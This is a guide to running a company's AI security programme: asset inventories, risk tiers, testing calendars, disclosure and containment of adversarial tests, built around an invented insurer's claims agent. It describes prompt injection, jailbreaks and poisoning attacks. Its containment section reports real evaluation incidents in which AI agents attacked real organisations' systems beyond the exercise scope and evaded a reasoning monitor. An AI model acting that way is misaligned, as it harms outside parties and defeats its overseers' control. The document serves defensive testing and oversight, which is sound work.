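# Running an AI security programme in a company: recurring adversarial tests, vulnerability disclosure and incident response

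## What an AI security programme covers and the terms it uses

An AI security programme is a company's recurring work to find weaknesses in the AI systems it runs, take in reports of weaknesses that other people find, and respond when something goes wrong. The company that puts an AI system to use is called the deployer. It usually builds on a model that another company, the model vendor, trained and supplies. Most of these systems rest on a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Some systems only answer questions, while others, called agents, also take actions through tools such as email, databases or code.

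Attacks on agents can do more harm, because an attacker who misleads an agent can use whatever it can do. Large companies are adopting agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among respondents at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at about 22 per cent. These figures rely on respondents' own descriptions of their employers, and they include organisations scaling agents in only one business function.

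### Testing, disclosure and incident response

Adversarial evaluation, also called red teaming, is a planned test in which people or programs attack an AI system to find out how it fails. It developed from penetration testing, in which a company hires testers to break into its networks or software within agreed limits and report how they got in.

Disclosure means reporting a weakness to the people who need to know about it. The finder is often a researcher or customer outside the company. Software companies usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the responsible party privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) describes some thirty years of that practice and proposes an equivalent for flaws in models.

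Incident response starts once harm has occurred or looks likely. Security teams already follow a cycle (prepare, detect, contain, remove the cause, recover, review), and a company that does this well for ordinary break-ins has most, but not all, of what it needs for AI incidents. *Responding to AI Incidents*, a briefing by Bruder, Lilley and Driscoll from the law firm Mayer Brown, calls strong cyber response an important foundation but warns that undue reliance on it "may backfire in some incidents".

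The three activities are much more useful together than separately. For example, a hypothetical insurer has an AI assistant that answers customers' questions and an AI claims agent that reads claim files and can approve payments. In a spring evaluation, testers find that a doctored repair invoice can cause the claims agent to approve a payment. The engineers then require a person's consent before the agent can approve anything above £200. The company adds the doctored invoice to its regression set, a fixed collection of past attacks that it runs again after every change.

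In June a researcher reports that the assistant sometimes shows details from another customer's claim. The team reproduces the fault, corrects the access rule that caused it, and turns the report into a test case. In August the agent makes a series of small payments because of false instructions that arrived by email. The spring evaluation had covered uploaded documents but not email, so the incident review leads the team to cover both in the autumn evaluation.

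### The parts of a system and the attacks on them

An attacker can reach a good deal more than the model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that several national agencies wrote together, describes an agentic system as the LLM plus external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. For a deployer drawing up an inventory, these are the parts to write down:

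- the model;
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation;
- retrieved documents, meaning files, web pages or database records that the system fetches while it works and adds to the model's input;
- memory, the notes that a system carries from one session into the next;
- tools and permissions, meaning the actions an agent can take and the access rights it takes them with;
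- the ordinary software around all of this, such as the login page, the databases and the code libraries.

The connections between the parts matter too, including how an application handles a model's output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, notes that some applications turn a model's output directly into a command and run it without human supervision. Anyone who can steer the output can then steer what the application does.

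The same catalogue sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal: to disrupt the service, make it work incorrectly, obtain private information, or get output that the system's restrictions should block.

- Prompt injection hides instructions in material that the system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its operator or user.
- A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse; a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request.
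- Prompt extraction gets a system to reveal its system prompt.
- Data extraction draws confidential information out of the training data, the retrieved documents or other people's conversations.
- Poisoning plants false or malicious material in training data, a document store or an agent's memory, where it takes effect later.
- Model extraction uses large numbers of queries to work out a model's internals or to build a copy that behaves like it.
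- Tool misuse turns an agent's legitimate tools to harmful ends.
- Privilege abuse exploits the credentials that an agent holds or inherits to reach systems outside its task.
- A supply chain attack tampers with a model, plugin or code library that the deployer relies on.
- Resource exhaustion makes the system do so much computation that it slows down or runs up a large bill.

Usage of the first term varies. Vassilev and colleagues call the hidden kind *indirect* prompt injection, to distinguish it from a user typing the overriding instructions directly into the system.

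Several classes of attack have well-known cases. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant silently leak data, and an attack on Google's Gemini that worked through its memory. One attack often combines classes, as at the invented insurer, where the attacker got in through prompt injection and caused the damage through tool misuse.

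Many companies start looking for risks with the ranked lists of the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), an open community of security practitioners. The project says it tested its latest top ten for LLM applications against thousands of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the first three, in order, as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more power to act than its task requires.

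According to SC Media, practitioners put prompt injection first because of the effort that goes into mitigating it, even though reported incidents are few. The order therefore does not show how often each risk occurs. The finding on excessive agency may be firmer. In a statement in OWASP's release, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says this is the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. Zenity sells protection for agents, so he has an interest in the point, but it is consistent with how the attacks work, because the harm an injected instruction can do depends on what the agent has permission to do.

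### Flaw, vulnerability and incident

Some risks on these lists can occur without an attacker. Misinformation is on OWASP's list for LLM applications, and a model can produce it without being asked to. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* lists both ambiguous prompts and poisoned inputs as causes of tool misuse. A programme that only looks for attackers will miss such failures, so it needs a broader term than "vulnerability".

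*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, uses *flaw* for the broadest category. It defines a flaw, in substance, as any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not an attacker is involved. The policy can be unwritten. If the insurer's assistant sometimes tells customers they are covered for flood damage when they are not, that is a flaw, even though nobody has attacked the system.

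A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The claims agent's readiness to obey text in an invoice is one, from the day the agent goes live and whether or not anybody has tried it. (Longpre and colleagues define the word more loosely, as conditions that may lead to an incident, which makes it nearly the same as what safety engineers call a hazard. The narrower sense is more useful to a deployer, who has to decide which reports call for a search for an adversary.)

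An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred. The August payments were an incident. It is also an incident if a customer believes what the assistant says about flood damage, buys no other cover and then loses the contents of a basement. That loss results from a flaw that is not a vulnerability.

Practitioners disagree about how to separate AI incidents from ordinary security incidents. Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected*, a presentation from Google's trust and safety team, reserves "AI incident" for failures in a model's output and logic, and puts prompt injection in a separate group of cyber incidents with an AI connection. Bruder and colleagues count prompt injection as an AI incident. They point out that the label can determine which team responds, which plan it follows and which legal duties apply. A deployer can adopt either scheme so long as it does so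 before an incident, so that its security team and AI team don't each wait for the other to handle the August payments.

### Where ordinary security practice strains

Penetration tests, disclosure and response plans developed around software that behaves the same way each time, changes only when its owner changes it, and stays fixed after a repair. AI systems break each of these assumptions to some degree.

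An LLM can give different outputs for identical inputs because it normally picks each next piece of text partly at random from the likely candidates. The claims agent may therefore ignore a doctored invoice on Monday and obey the same invoice on Tuesday. If an attack works one time in twenty, a tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of seeing it fail and may record the system as safe. This randomness also hampers investigators. Bruder and colleagues warn that it can be hard to reproduce an issue and to tell malicious activity from merely unexpected output.

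Behaviour also changes when the vendor updates the model. A deployer that accesses the model over the internet may find that a new version refuses an old jailbreak, is vulnerable to a new one, or interprets the system prompt slightly differently, even though the deployer has changed nothing. A test result therefore applies to the version and configuration tested, which the model's name alone does not identify. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes and is available through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told them that repairing a flaw requires knowing the model, version, access channel and location, but most reporting forms have a standard field only for the model's name.

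The hardest difference is that many weaknesses have no patch. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. An LLM, however, receives the developer's instructions, the customer's question and the text of the invoice as one stream, from which it predicts the next piece of text. Developers can make a successful attack less likely by training the model to prioritise some instructions or by marking which passages are data, but neither step guarantees that the model will never treat data as an instruction.

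Vassilev and colleagues give the same diagnosis, but they compare the weakness to the one behind SQL injection, a comparison David C considers dangerous. His concern is that a security team that treats prompt injection like SQL injection will wait for a proper fix, and he thinks there is a good chance that none will come. Research on defences is active, but the safe assumption for a company planning next year's work is that some attacks will get through.

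A "fix" for prompt injection therefore means that attacks succeed less often or achieve less when they do, whereas a fix for a bug in the insurer's login page removes the hole. David C puts most weight on limits that do not depend on the model's judgement. He passes on other practitioners' rule that when an LLM processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent reading a stranger's invoice, for example, should be able to do no more than the stranger could. He adds that if a business cannot accept the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use for an LLM.

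### Who controls what

The deployer mostly controls limits of this kind but does not control the model. Vassilev and colleagues observe that in generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. Between the model vendor and the deployer there may be an integrator, a company that builds the application around the model and sells it on. A deployer that builds its own application is its own integrator. The usual division is as follows, though contracts vary.

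| Part of the system | Who usually controls it | What the deployer can do about a weakness there |
|---|---|---|
| Model and its safety training | Model vendor | Report it, change model or version, restrict what the output can set off |
| System prompt | Integrator or deployer | Rewrite it and test again, or ask the integrator to |
| Retrieved documents | Deployer, though outsiders write many of them | Narrow the sources, control who can add to them |
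| Memory | Integrator designs it, deployer sets the rules for its use | Delete entries, shorten how long they last, keep customers' records apart |
| Tools and permissions | Deployer, within what the integrator built | Remove tools, lower limits, require a person's approval |
| Surrounding software | Whoever built or hosts each component | Patch it or press the supplier to, as with any other software |

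A fault in a model can affect every application further down this chain, and each application adds exposures of its own, such as the customer files that the insurer connects to its assistant. Information does not always reach the companies that need it. If the insurer bought its claims agent from an integrator, it may not learn that the vendor has replaced the underlying model unless the contract requires the integrator to tell it. After an incident, another company may hold the records that would explain what the agent did. Bruder and colleagues list reliance on third parties among the things that make AI investigations hard.

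An outside report can stall in the same way. If a researcher shows the insurer a jailbreak that works on the underlying model, the insurer can tighten its own application, but only the vendor can retrain the model. Other companies using the model are exposed in the meantime. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of such reports do not share them with other groups by default, so whoever discovers a flaw has to notify each affected company separately.

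## Setting the calendar: inventory, risk tiers and triggers for testing

The testing calendar starts from a list of the company's AI systems, because a company cannot schedule tests for a system it does not know it has. Before it can sensibly decide how often to test, the company also needs to rank the systems by the harm each could do and give each one an owner.

The invented insurer sells home and motor insurance, and it built its customer assistant and claims agent on a vendor's model. Its head of technology believes the company runs nine AI systems.

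### The inventory

The company actually has 14 AI systems. It built or commissioned nine of them, and the other five were added to products it already used. For example, an update gave the office suite an assistant that reads staff email, and the telephone system now summarises calls. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, notes that suppliers increasingly embed AI in existing systems and that buyers may struggle to tell which products contain it.

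The purchasing team can ask each supplier whether its product uses a model, which one, and whether the customer can turn it off. Expense claims show subscriptions that staff took out on their own. NIST also suggests separating AI tools' traffic from other traffic on the company's network, which may reveal undeclared tools.

Besides the parts of the system, such as its system prompt, memory and tools, a useful inventory entry contains:

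- the supplier, and the model and version as exactly as the supplier will disclose them;
- the data the system can reach;
- everyone who can put text in front of it, including outsiders;
- the people and systems that receive its output;
- its owner, its tier, and the dates of its last change and last test.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires an inventory that covers how assets depend on and connect to one another. When the insurer maps these connections, it discovers that the telephone system saves its call summaries in the claim file and that the claims agent reads the whole file. Anything a caller says can therefore reach an agent that approves payments.

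### Risk tiers

The insurer sorts its systems by the data they reach, the actions they can take and the people they affect.

| | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reached | Confidential records about many people | Confidential material, but only what the member of staff using the system could open anyway | Public or harmless internal material |
| Actions permitted | Moves money, changes records or writes to outsiders without a person's approval | Proposes actions that a person approves | Produces text or images only |
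| People affected | Customers rely directly on its answers or decisions | Staff rely on it for decisions about customers | Nobody's cover, money or job depends on it |

A system goes into the highest tier that any row gives it. Averaging the rows would wrongly put an agent that can move money but sees only harmless data in a middle tier.

Three of the insurer's systems are in the high tier: the claims agent, the customer assistant and a renewals agent that changes premiums and cancels lapsed policies. The five in the middle tier are the office assistant, the call summariser, a tool that summarises medical reports in injury claims, a model that flags possible fraud for investigators, and a coding assistant. The low tier holds a drafting tool for marketing copy, an image generator, a translator for public web pages, a spreadsheet formula helper, a search tool for the staff handbook and a training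 quiz.

The £200 limit does not move the claims agent down a tier, because the agent still approves smaller payments on its own. The call summariser stays in the middle tier, and the testers cover the route from the summariser to the claims agent when they evaluate the agent.

A system's tier reflects its current setup, so a new permission can immediately move the system to a higher tier. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence*, a guidance page for companies that run agents, ties the testing interval to both the risk tier and the pace of change. A middle-tier system that gets new tools every month may need the high-tier schedule for a while.

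### An owner who can stop a release

NIST wants a human to be responsible for what each AI system does. For testing to have any effect, that person also needs the power to stop a release. The company should grant that power in writing in advance, because they are most likely to need it after marketing has announced a launch date.

At the insurer, the head of claims owns the claims agent. She has her own reasons to want a new version live, so either she or the head of security can stop a release. Only the chief operating officer can overrule them, in writing and with an end date for the exception. Each owner has a deputy.

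An owner cannot stop a supplier from releasing a new version of a bought product, but she can switch the feature off, withdraw its access to data, or stay on the older version if the supplier allows it. ETSI recommends that developers help their customers evaluate model changes, for instance by offering preview access and keeping separate versions available. This is only a recommendation, so a deployer that wants either should ask for it in the contract.

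### Triggers and the calendar

A trigger is an event that requires a test outside the calendar. The insurer's list is:

- a new model or model version, including one that the vendor introduces;
- a change to the system prompt, a filter or the memory settings;
- a new tool, or a wider permission for an existing one;
- a new source of documents or messages;
- a new group of users, such as customers starting to use a tool built for staff;
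- an incident, a credible outside report, or a newly published attack on a similar system.

Each trigger calls for a manual retest, which takes about a day and a half. Smaller changes get only an automated run of the regression set. Software can do much of the work of updating that set. SecurityBrief US describes a Microsoft system called RAMPART that turns red-team findings into repeatable tests.

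The full calendar looks like this.

| When | What happens | Owner | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At each change | Run the regression set; if the change is a trigger, add a short retest by a person | System owner | Description of the change, regression set, earlier results | Decision to release, release with limits or stop |
| Weekly | Run the regression set on high-tier systems even if nobody has recorded a change; read new reports, alerts and research | Head of security | Change log, vendor notices, monitoring alerts, published attacks | List of retests to do; new cases for the regression set |
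| Monthly | Compare the inventory with purchasing and access records; chase late fixes | Programme manager | Inventory, invoices, access lists, open findings | Corrected inventory and tiers; list of overdue fixes |
| Quarterly | Evaluate every high-tier system and two or three from the middle tier; hold the review meeting | Test lead for the evaluations, chief operating officer for the meeting | Inventory, earlier findings, new attack methods | Findings, retest results, minuted decisions |
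| Yearly | Check low-tier systems; reconsider every tier, trigger and interval; set the budget | Chief operating officer | Four quarters of results, incidents, staff time used | Next year's calendar and person-days |

The weekly run is meant to catch unannounced changes. If the claims agent resisted a set of old attacks for two months and no longer resists several of them, something has probably changed, even if the change log is empty. The weekly reading should include academic work because, according to NIST, new jailbreaks and prompt injection techniques are more likely to appear in AI journals than in the usual security sources.

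### The quarterly review meeting

The meeting is for decisions that no single system owner can make, mostly about money, deadlines and risks the company will accept. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, provides a starting agenda. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical national edition. The standard requires top management to review the status of earlier actions, relevant changes inside and outside the company, the needs of interested parties, trends in faults, measurements and audit results, and opportunities to improve. The results must include decisions, and the company must keep a record of them.

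The insurer's version takes 90 minutes. The system owners, the head of security, the test lead, a lawyer and someone from purchasing attend, and the chief operating officer chairs. The agenda is:

1. actions from the last meeting, with the late ones first;
2. new systems, retired systems and changes of tier;
3. test results for each system, next to those of the previous quarter;
4. what the tests left out;
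5. overdue fixes, and exceptions about to expire;
6. outside reports and incidents;
7. changes on the way, such as a vendor's next model or a new tool;
8. next quarter's tests and the person-days for them.

The insurer added the fourth item, which is not on the ISO list, because its spring evaluation had left out email, the channel the August attacker used. If those at the spring meeting had recorded that gap, someone could have asked for a quick test or cut off the channel until the autumn.

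Comparing quarters under the third item takes some care. Microsoft sensibly advises running both the original attack scenarios and newly developed ones each time. A failure on a new scenario after a model update doesn't show that the update made the agent less secure, because the agent might have failed it on the old model too. Microsoft's guidance nevertheless treats such failures as a security regression if the agent passed everything at deployment. A failure on a scenario that the agent used to pass is much better evidence that the update caused the problem, so the insurer reports old and new attacks separately.

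For every serious finding still open, the people at the meeting choose one of four outcomes: fix it by a set date, restrict the system in the meantime, accept the risk until a set date, or switch the system off. Noting the finding does not count as a decision. The minutes record the choice, the date and the person responsible.

### Why quarterly?

The case for quarterly testing comes from company schedules, since nothing about AI systems or their attackers follows a three-month cycle. Budgets and board meetings already run by the quarter, so a quarterly result reaches the people who control spending while they can still act on it.

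The testing schedule also has to allow time for repairs. At the insurer, testers spend the first three weeks of a quarter on the high-tier systems and report their findings in week four. Engineers make changes in weeks five to nine, and the testers check those changes in weeks ten and eleven. The review meeting is in week twelve, which leaves one week to plan the next round. If the insurer ran full evaluations every month, the testers would begin each round with most of the previous findings still open and would spend much of the round finding them again.

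The argument for testing at every change is that a test result goes out of date as soon as the system changes. NIST adds that even small changes may introduce risks nobody can know in advance, and that the only way to learn a change's effect may be to make it and test the result. On this view, a company that changes a system but waits until the end of the quarter to test it is running an untested system in the meantime.

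If changes arrive at random times between quarterly tests, they wait up to 90 days to be tested, and about 45 days on average. Suppose triggers get 80% of changes tested within a day, while the rest wait for the next quarterly test. The average wait is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 45 = 9.8 days, or about 10. The same calculation gives these average waits, in days, for other test intervals, counting a month as 30 days.

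| Calendar tests | No triggers | Triggers catch 80% | Triggers catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Quarterly | 45 | 10 | 5 |
| Twice a year | 90 | 19 | 10 |
| Yearly | 180 | 37 | 19 |

With triggers in place, nearly all of the remaining wait for testing comes from changes the triggers miss. Raising the share they catch from 80% to 90% therefore shortens the wait about as much as doubling the number of calendar tests, and is probably cheaper. This requires writing notice of model updates into contracts and connecting the release process to the regression set so that engineers can't skip the tests.

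The 80% is an assumption, but a company can measure its own figure. At each quarterly evaluation, the testers compare the current system with its change log and count the changes that no trigger caught. The calculation is optimistic in some respects. It covers only the wait for a test, which may miss the problem, and leaves out the time needed for a fix. It also assumes that teams don't time their releases around the tests. If a team always releases just after the quarterly test and its changes escape the triggers, each change goes untested for nearly 90 days.

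Triggers alone would not be enough, because a system can become easier to attack without changing. Attackers learn new methods, and a short retest focused on the latest change gives testers little time to try them. Replacing every triggered retest with a full evaluation would solve this, but at 15 person-days each, the insurer's 20 a year would take 300 person-days. The reasonable compromise is automated tests at every change, short retests at triggers, and scheduled full evaluations by people. A security specialist at Scale AI, which runs red-teaming exercises, recommends a similar division, with automation for the baseline attacks and human testers to discover new kinds of failure.

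### What published guidance says about frequency

Few published documents specify how often to test, and the two clearest examples come from vendors. Microsoft calls quarterly tests for high-risk agents and twice-yearly tests for lower-risk ones "a reasonable starting cadence", with extra tests after significant changes such as a model upgrade or a new tool connection. The Scale AI specialist recommends monthly exercises for high-risk systems and quarterly ones for the rest. Neither gives evidence for these intervals, and each promotes its own platform on the same page. Microsoft's figure also refers to scans, which its software can schedule and run automatically, so it is little help in deciding how often a company needs a three-week evaluation by people.

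The standards bodies leave the interval to the company:

- **ISO/IEC 42001.** The text in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition requires risk assessments "at planned intervals" or when significant changes are proposed or occur. It uses the same phrase, "planned intervals", for impact assessments, internal audits and management reviews. None of these is an adversarial test, although a test can supply evidence for all of them.
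- **NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.** NIST calls for ongoing monitoring and periodic review, and makes it part of the company's task to determine how frequent that review should be.
- **NIST's cyber-AI profile.** In the parts that deal with governance and risk assessment, NIST's drafters ask for "frequent" or "regular" updates to policy and risk tolerance, with no interval. The draft is not final. NIST is still reviewing comments and has renamed the project NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, where SI stands for super intelligence.
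- **ETSI EN 304 223.** ETSI requires operators to test a system before they deploy it, and requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use. It recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. The word "regular" appears in connection with reviews of the threat model, the company's analysis of who might attack and how.

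Financial regulation is more specific about how often to test, though it covers IT in general rather than AI. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires all but the smallest financial companies to test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Companies that regulators select must also undergo a simulated attack on live systems at least every three years. An insurer operating in the EU would find it hard to argue that paying claims is not an important function, so its claims agent probably needs testing at least once a year.

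A company that chooses quarterly testing therefore has to justify the interval by its own risks and rate of change, rather than by citing a standard. Once it has written the interval down, it can be held to it, because an internal audit under ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether the company meets its own requirements as well as those of the standard. A company that commits to monthly tests but runs only four a year will look worse than one that committed to quarterly tests and ran them.

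### What the calendar costs, and what to cut

The insurer's plan needs 276 person-days a year. At about 220 working days per person, that is one and a quarter full-time staff, not counting the engineers who make the repairs. The last column shows a version for a company that can staff only half of those days.

| Work | Full plan | Person-days | Half-budget plan | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
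| 3 high-tier systems | Quarterly, 15 days each time | 180 | One 15-day and three 5-day evaluations a year | 90 |
| 5 middle-tier systems | Twice a year, 6 days each time | 60 | Once a year, 3 days | 15 |
| 6 low-tier systems | Once a year, 1 day | 6 | Once a year, half a day | 3 |
| Triggered retests | 20 a year, 1.5 days each | 30 | Unchanged | 30 |
| Total | | 276 | | 138 |

Triggered retests should be the last tests to cut, even though nobody books them in advance. Dropping them would save 30 person-days but raise the average wait for a test on a high-tier system from about 10 days to 45. Halving the number of full evaluations on those systems would save 90 person-days and raise the wait to only about 19 days.

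The half-budget plan keeps four rounds a year for the high tier but makes three of them short. Two full evaluations a year would take the same 30 person-days per system and give testers more time to look for unfamiliar attacks, but a missed change could go undiscovered for longer. Four rounds are probably better for a system that changes often, like the claims agent, while two full evaluations may find more in one that has hardly changed in a year.

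The deepest cut is to the middle tier, from 60 person-days to 15. Three days once a year is enough to check little more than the obvious routes into the office assistant. The insurer can compensate a little by running the regression set on these systems monthly, which takes computing time but few person-days.

The company can also reduce the testing it needs. Under the full plan, a high-tier system takes 60 person-days a year and a middle-tier one takes 12. The renewals agent would qualify for the middle tier if it could read only the policy that a member of staff has open and needed that person's approval for each cancellation or new premium. That would save 48 person-days a year, about a third of the shortfall, and an attack that the testers missed would do less damage.

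## Carrying out a quarterly adversarial evaluation

The invented insurer schedules 15 person-days of testing for the claims agent each quarter. The test lead divides them as follows for the autumn evaluation, the first since the August payments.

| Step | What it produces | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and permission | A signed scope document | 1 |
| Threat model and choice of attacks | Attack goals, each with a definition of success | 1 |
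| Containment | A sealed test copy of the system | 2.5 |
| Regression set | A result for every old attack | 0.5 |
| New attacks | Transcripts and logs | 6 |
| Grading | A list of confirmed successes | 1.5 |
| Report | Findings with owners and dates | 1 |
| Retest | A result for each repair, and new cases for the regression set | 1.5 |

### Scope and permission

The scope document specifies the system and its exact version, the inputs testers may use, the actions they may take, the dates, the people who can halt the test, and what the test excludes. The autumn scope covers uploaded documents, email, and the call summaries in claim files. It excludes the login page and the hosting company's servers, which have their own penetration tests.

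The head of claims and the head of security both sign the authorisation for the test. They can only authorise testing of what the insurer controls, so the test lead also checks the contracts with the model vendor and the hosting company, which may restrict attacks or require notice.

The signatories also have to decide whether to test the model alone or the whole application. Attacking the model alone is quick and allows a fair comparison between vendors' models, but it leaves out the tools, documents and permissions through which an attack does its damage. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), an account of a large public competition in attacking agents, gives the example of a user who gets a medical assistant to look up and disclose another patient's records. Testing the model alone couldn't have shown this, because the harm came from the lookup tool. A deployer should normally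 test the whole application, and test the model alone only to find the source of a failure.

Testing the live system covers the real filters, the real data and the staff who would have to notice an attack. But a successful attack on the live claims agent would pay out real money or expose a real customer. A copy is safer and the testers can reset it between attempts, although it may differ from the live system in ways nobody has noticed. The insurer therefore compares the copy's model version, system prompt, filters and permissions with the live ones before attacking the copy. On the live system, the testers send only one harmless marked message to check whether the monitoring raises an alert.

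The insurer also has to decide who does the testing. Its own staff know how claims work and can start on the first day, but they may share the engineers' assumptions and may find it awkward to fail a colleague's work. Outsiders are more independent and have seen other companies' systems fail, but they need time to learn this one. If they get little access or information, they may find nothing only because they never reached the weak part. The insurer uses its own team in three quarters of each year and an outside team in the fourth. It gives the outsiders the system prompt and the full list of tools, because a real attacker might need weeks to work these out and the insurer would rather not pay the outsiders to do the same.

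### The threat model

The insurer's threat model for the claims agent starts with the likely attackers: a claimant who wants more than the policy allows, a stranger who can send email, and a caller whose words end up in a call summary. The agent approves payments and drafts the letters explaining its decisions to claimants, so an attacker could gain money or information.

The team could instead start from a published catalogue. MITRE ATLAS, kept by the US non-profit MITRE, groups techniques for attacking AI systems by their purpose in an attack, such as gaining access or extracting data, so it is useful for working out how someone might get from an email to a payment. The OWASP lists rank kinds of risk and are better for finding gaps. Catalogues include attacks the team would miss if it worked only from its own worries, but a team that uses nothing else may spend days on attacks that could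 do the insurer little harm.

The insurer sets its goals first and then goes through both catalogues looking for anything it has missed. It chooses five goals.

| Attack goal | Attacker and input | Class of attack | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a payment that the claim does not justify | Claimant, uploaded document | Prompt injection, tool misuse | The test ledger shows an approved payment |
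| Get more than £200 without a person's consent | Stranger, email | Prompt injection, tool misuse | Payments on one claim total over £200 with no consent on record |
| Obtain another customer's details | Claimant, uploaded document | Data extraction | A letter contains data from a different claim |
| Plant false facts that affect a later decision | Caller, call summary | Poisoning | The agent approves a payment that it refused before the call |
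| Learn the rules for automatic approval | Claimant, email | Prompt extraction | A letter reveals part of the system prompt |

The second goal is to reproduce the August incident, and the third is to test a different system for the problem described in the June report. When the team checks the catalogues, it finds that no goal covers resource exhaustion. The team leaves resource exhaustion out because the hosting contract caps the bill, and records that reason.

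### Containing the test

Before running an attack, the team has to make sure the test cannot affect people outside it. Organisations with far more AI experience than an insurer failed to do this in 2026.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models were attempting hacking exercises with fictional targets, in an environment built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model attacked that company and reached a database of production data. In another, 15 real systems ran harmful software that the model had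 put online.

Anthropic found these cases by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that models under test had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two victims that Anthropic could reach by then had not noticed anything. In a later assessment, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

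The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran 122 attempts at a hacking exercise in July using seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Internet access was deliberately switched on, and the developers' cyber filters were switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The misconfiguration here was in the task, where a faulty prompt led the agent in a number of runs to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its scope. AISI says this does not fully explain what happened, since some agents with correct instructions also acted outside the exercise.

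AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says several cases came close to causing it. Dey's Reuters report, *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, mentions a similar incident involving Meta without describing it.

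Both organisations paused some of their testing. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company says it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a classifier, a program that watches for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal exercises into stronger isolation, and it now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to:

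- run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation;
- have the model try to escape the environment first, under close supervision and without internet access;
- confirm that the exercise is solvable, because agents that cannot reach a target often look for another way;
- state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment, which may be false;
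- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and stop any run that leaves the agreed scope.

AISI made similar changes. It now requires a reason for giving agents internet access, monitors tests as they run, and checks that each task can be solved within its scope. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that most of its evaluations could resume that week.

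Some of these measures are more dependable than others. In July, Anthropic thought that a prompt with a clear scope would probably have prevented the internet access, but its later experiments make that look less certain. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found that a monitor meant to review the model's reasoning after a run would have missed this case, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

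The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI (2026) likewise says that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A blocked network connection meets this requirement, unlike an instruction in a prompt, which the model may not follow.

Anthropic's rules do not bind the insurer, which uses a generally available model with its safeguards on. The insurer's test is also less dangerous, since nobody tells the claims agent to hack anything. But the agent can send money and letters, and the testers may use a second model to write attacks, whose job is much closer to that of the models in these incidents. The insurer therefore takes these precautions:

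- the test copy's payments go to a dummy ledger, and its letters go to a mailbox that delivers nothing;
- the network blocks every outside connection except the one to the model, and an engineer confirms this by trying to reach the real payment system from inside;
- the test customers are invented, and any web or email address in their claims belongs to the insurer;
- the passwords and keys in the test copy expire when the test ends;
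- a person watches each automated run and has already practised stopping one.

Anthropic's rule about solvable exercises needs some adaptation, because the test is supposed to find out whether an attacking model can succeed, and if the claims agent is secure, the model can't. The testers therefore tell the attacking model that failure is an acceptable result. They also run it once against a deliberately weakened copy of the agent. If it can't get a payment out of that copy, something is wrong with the test.

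### Old attacks and new ones

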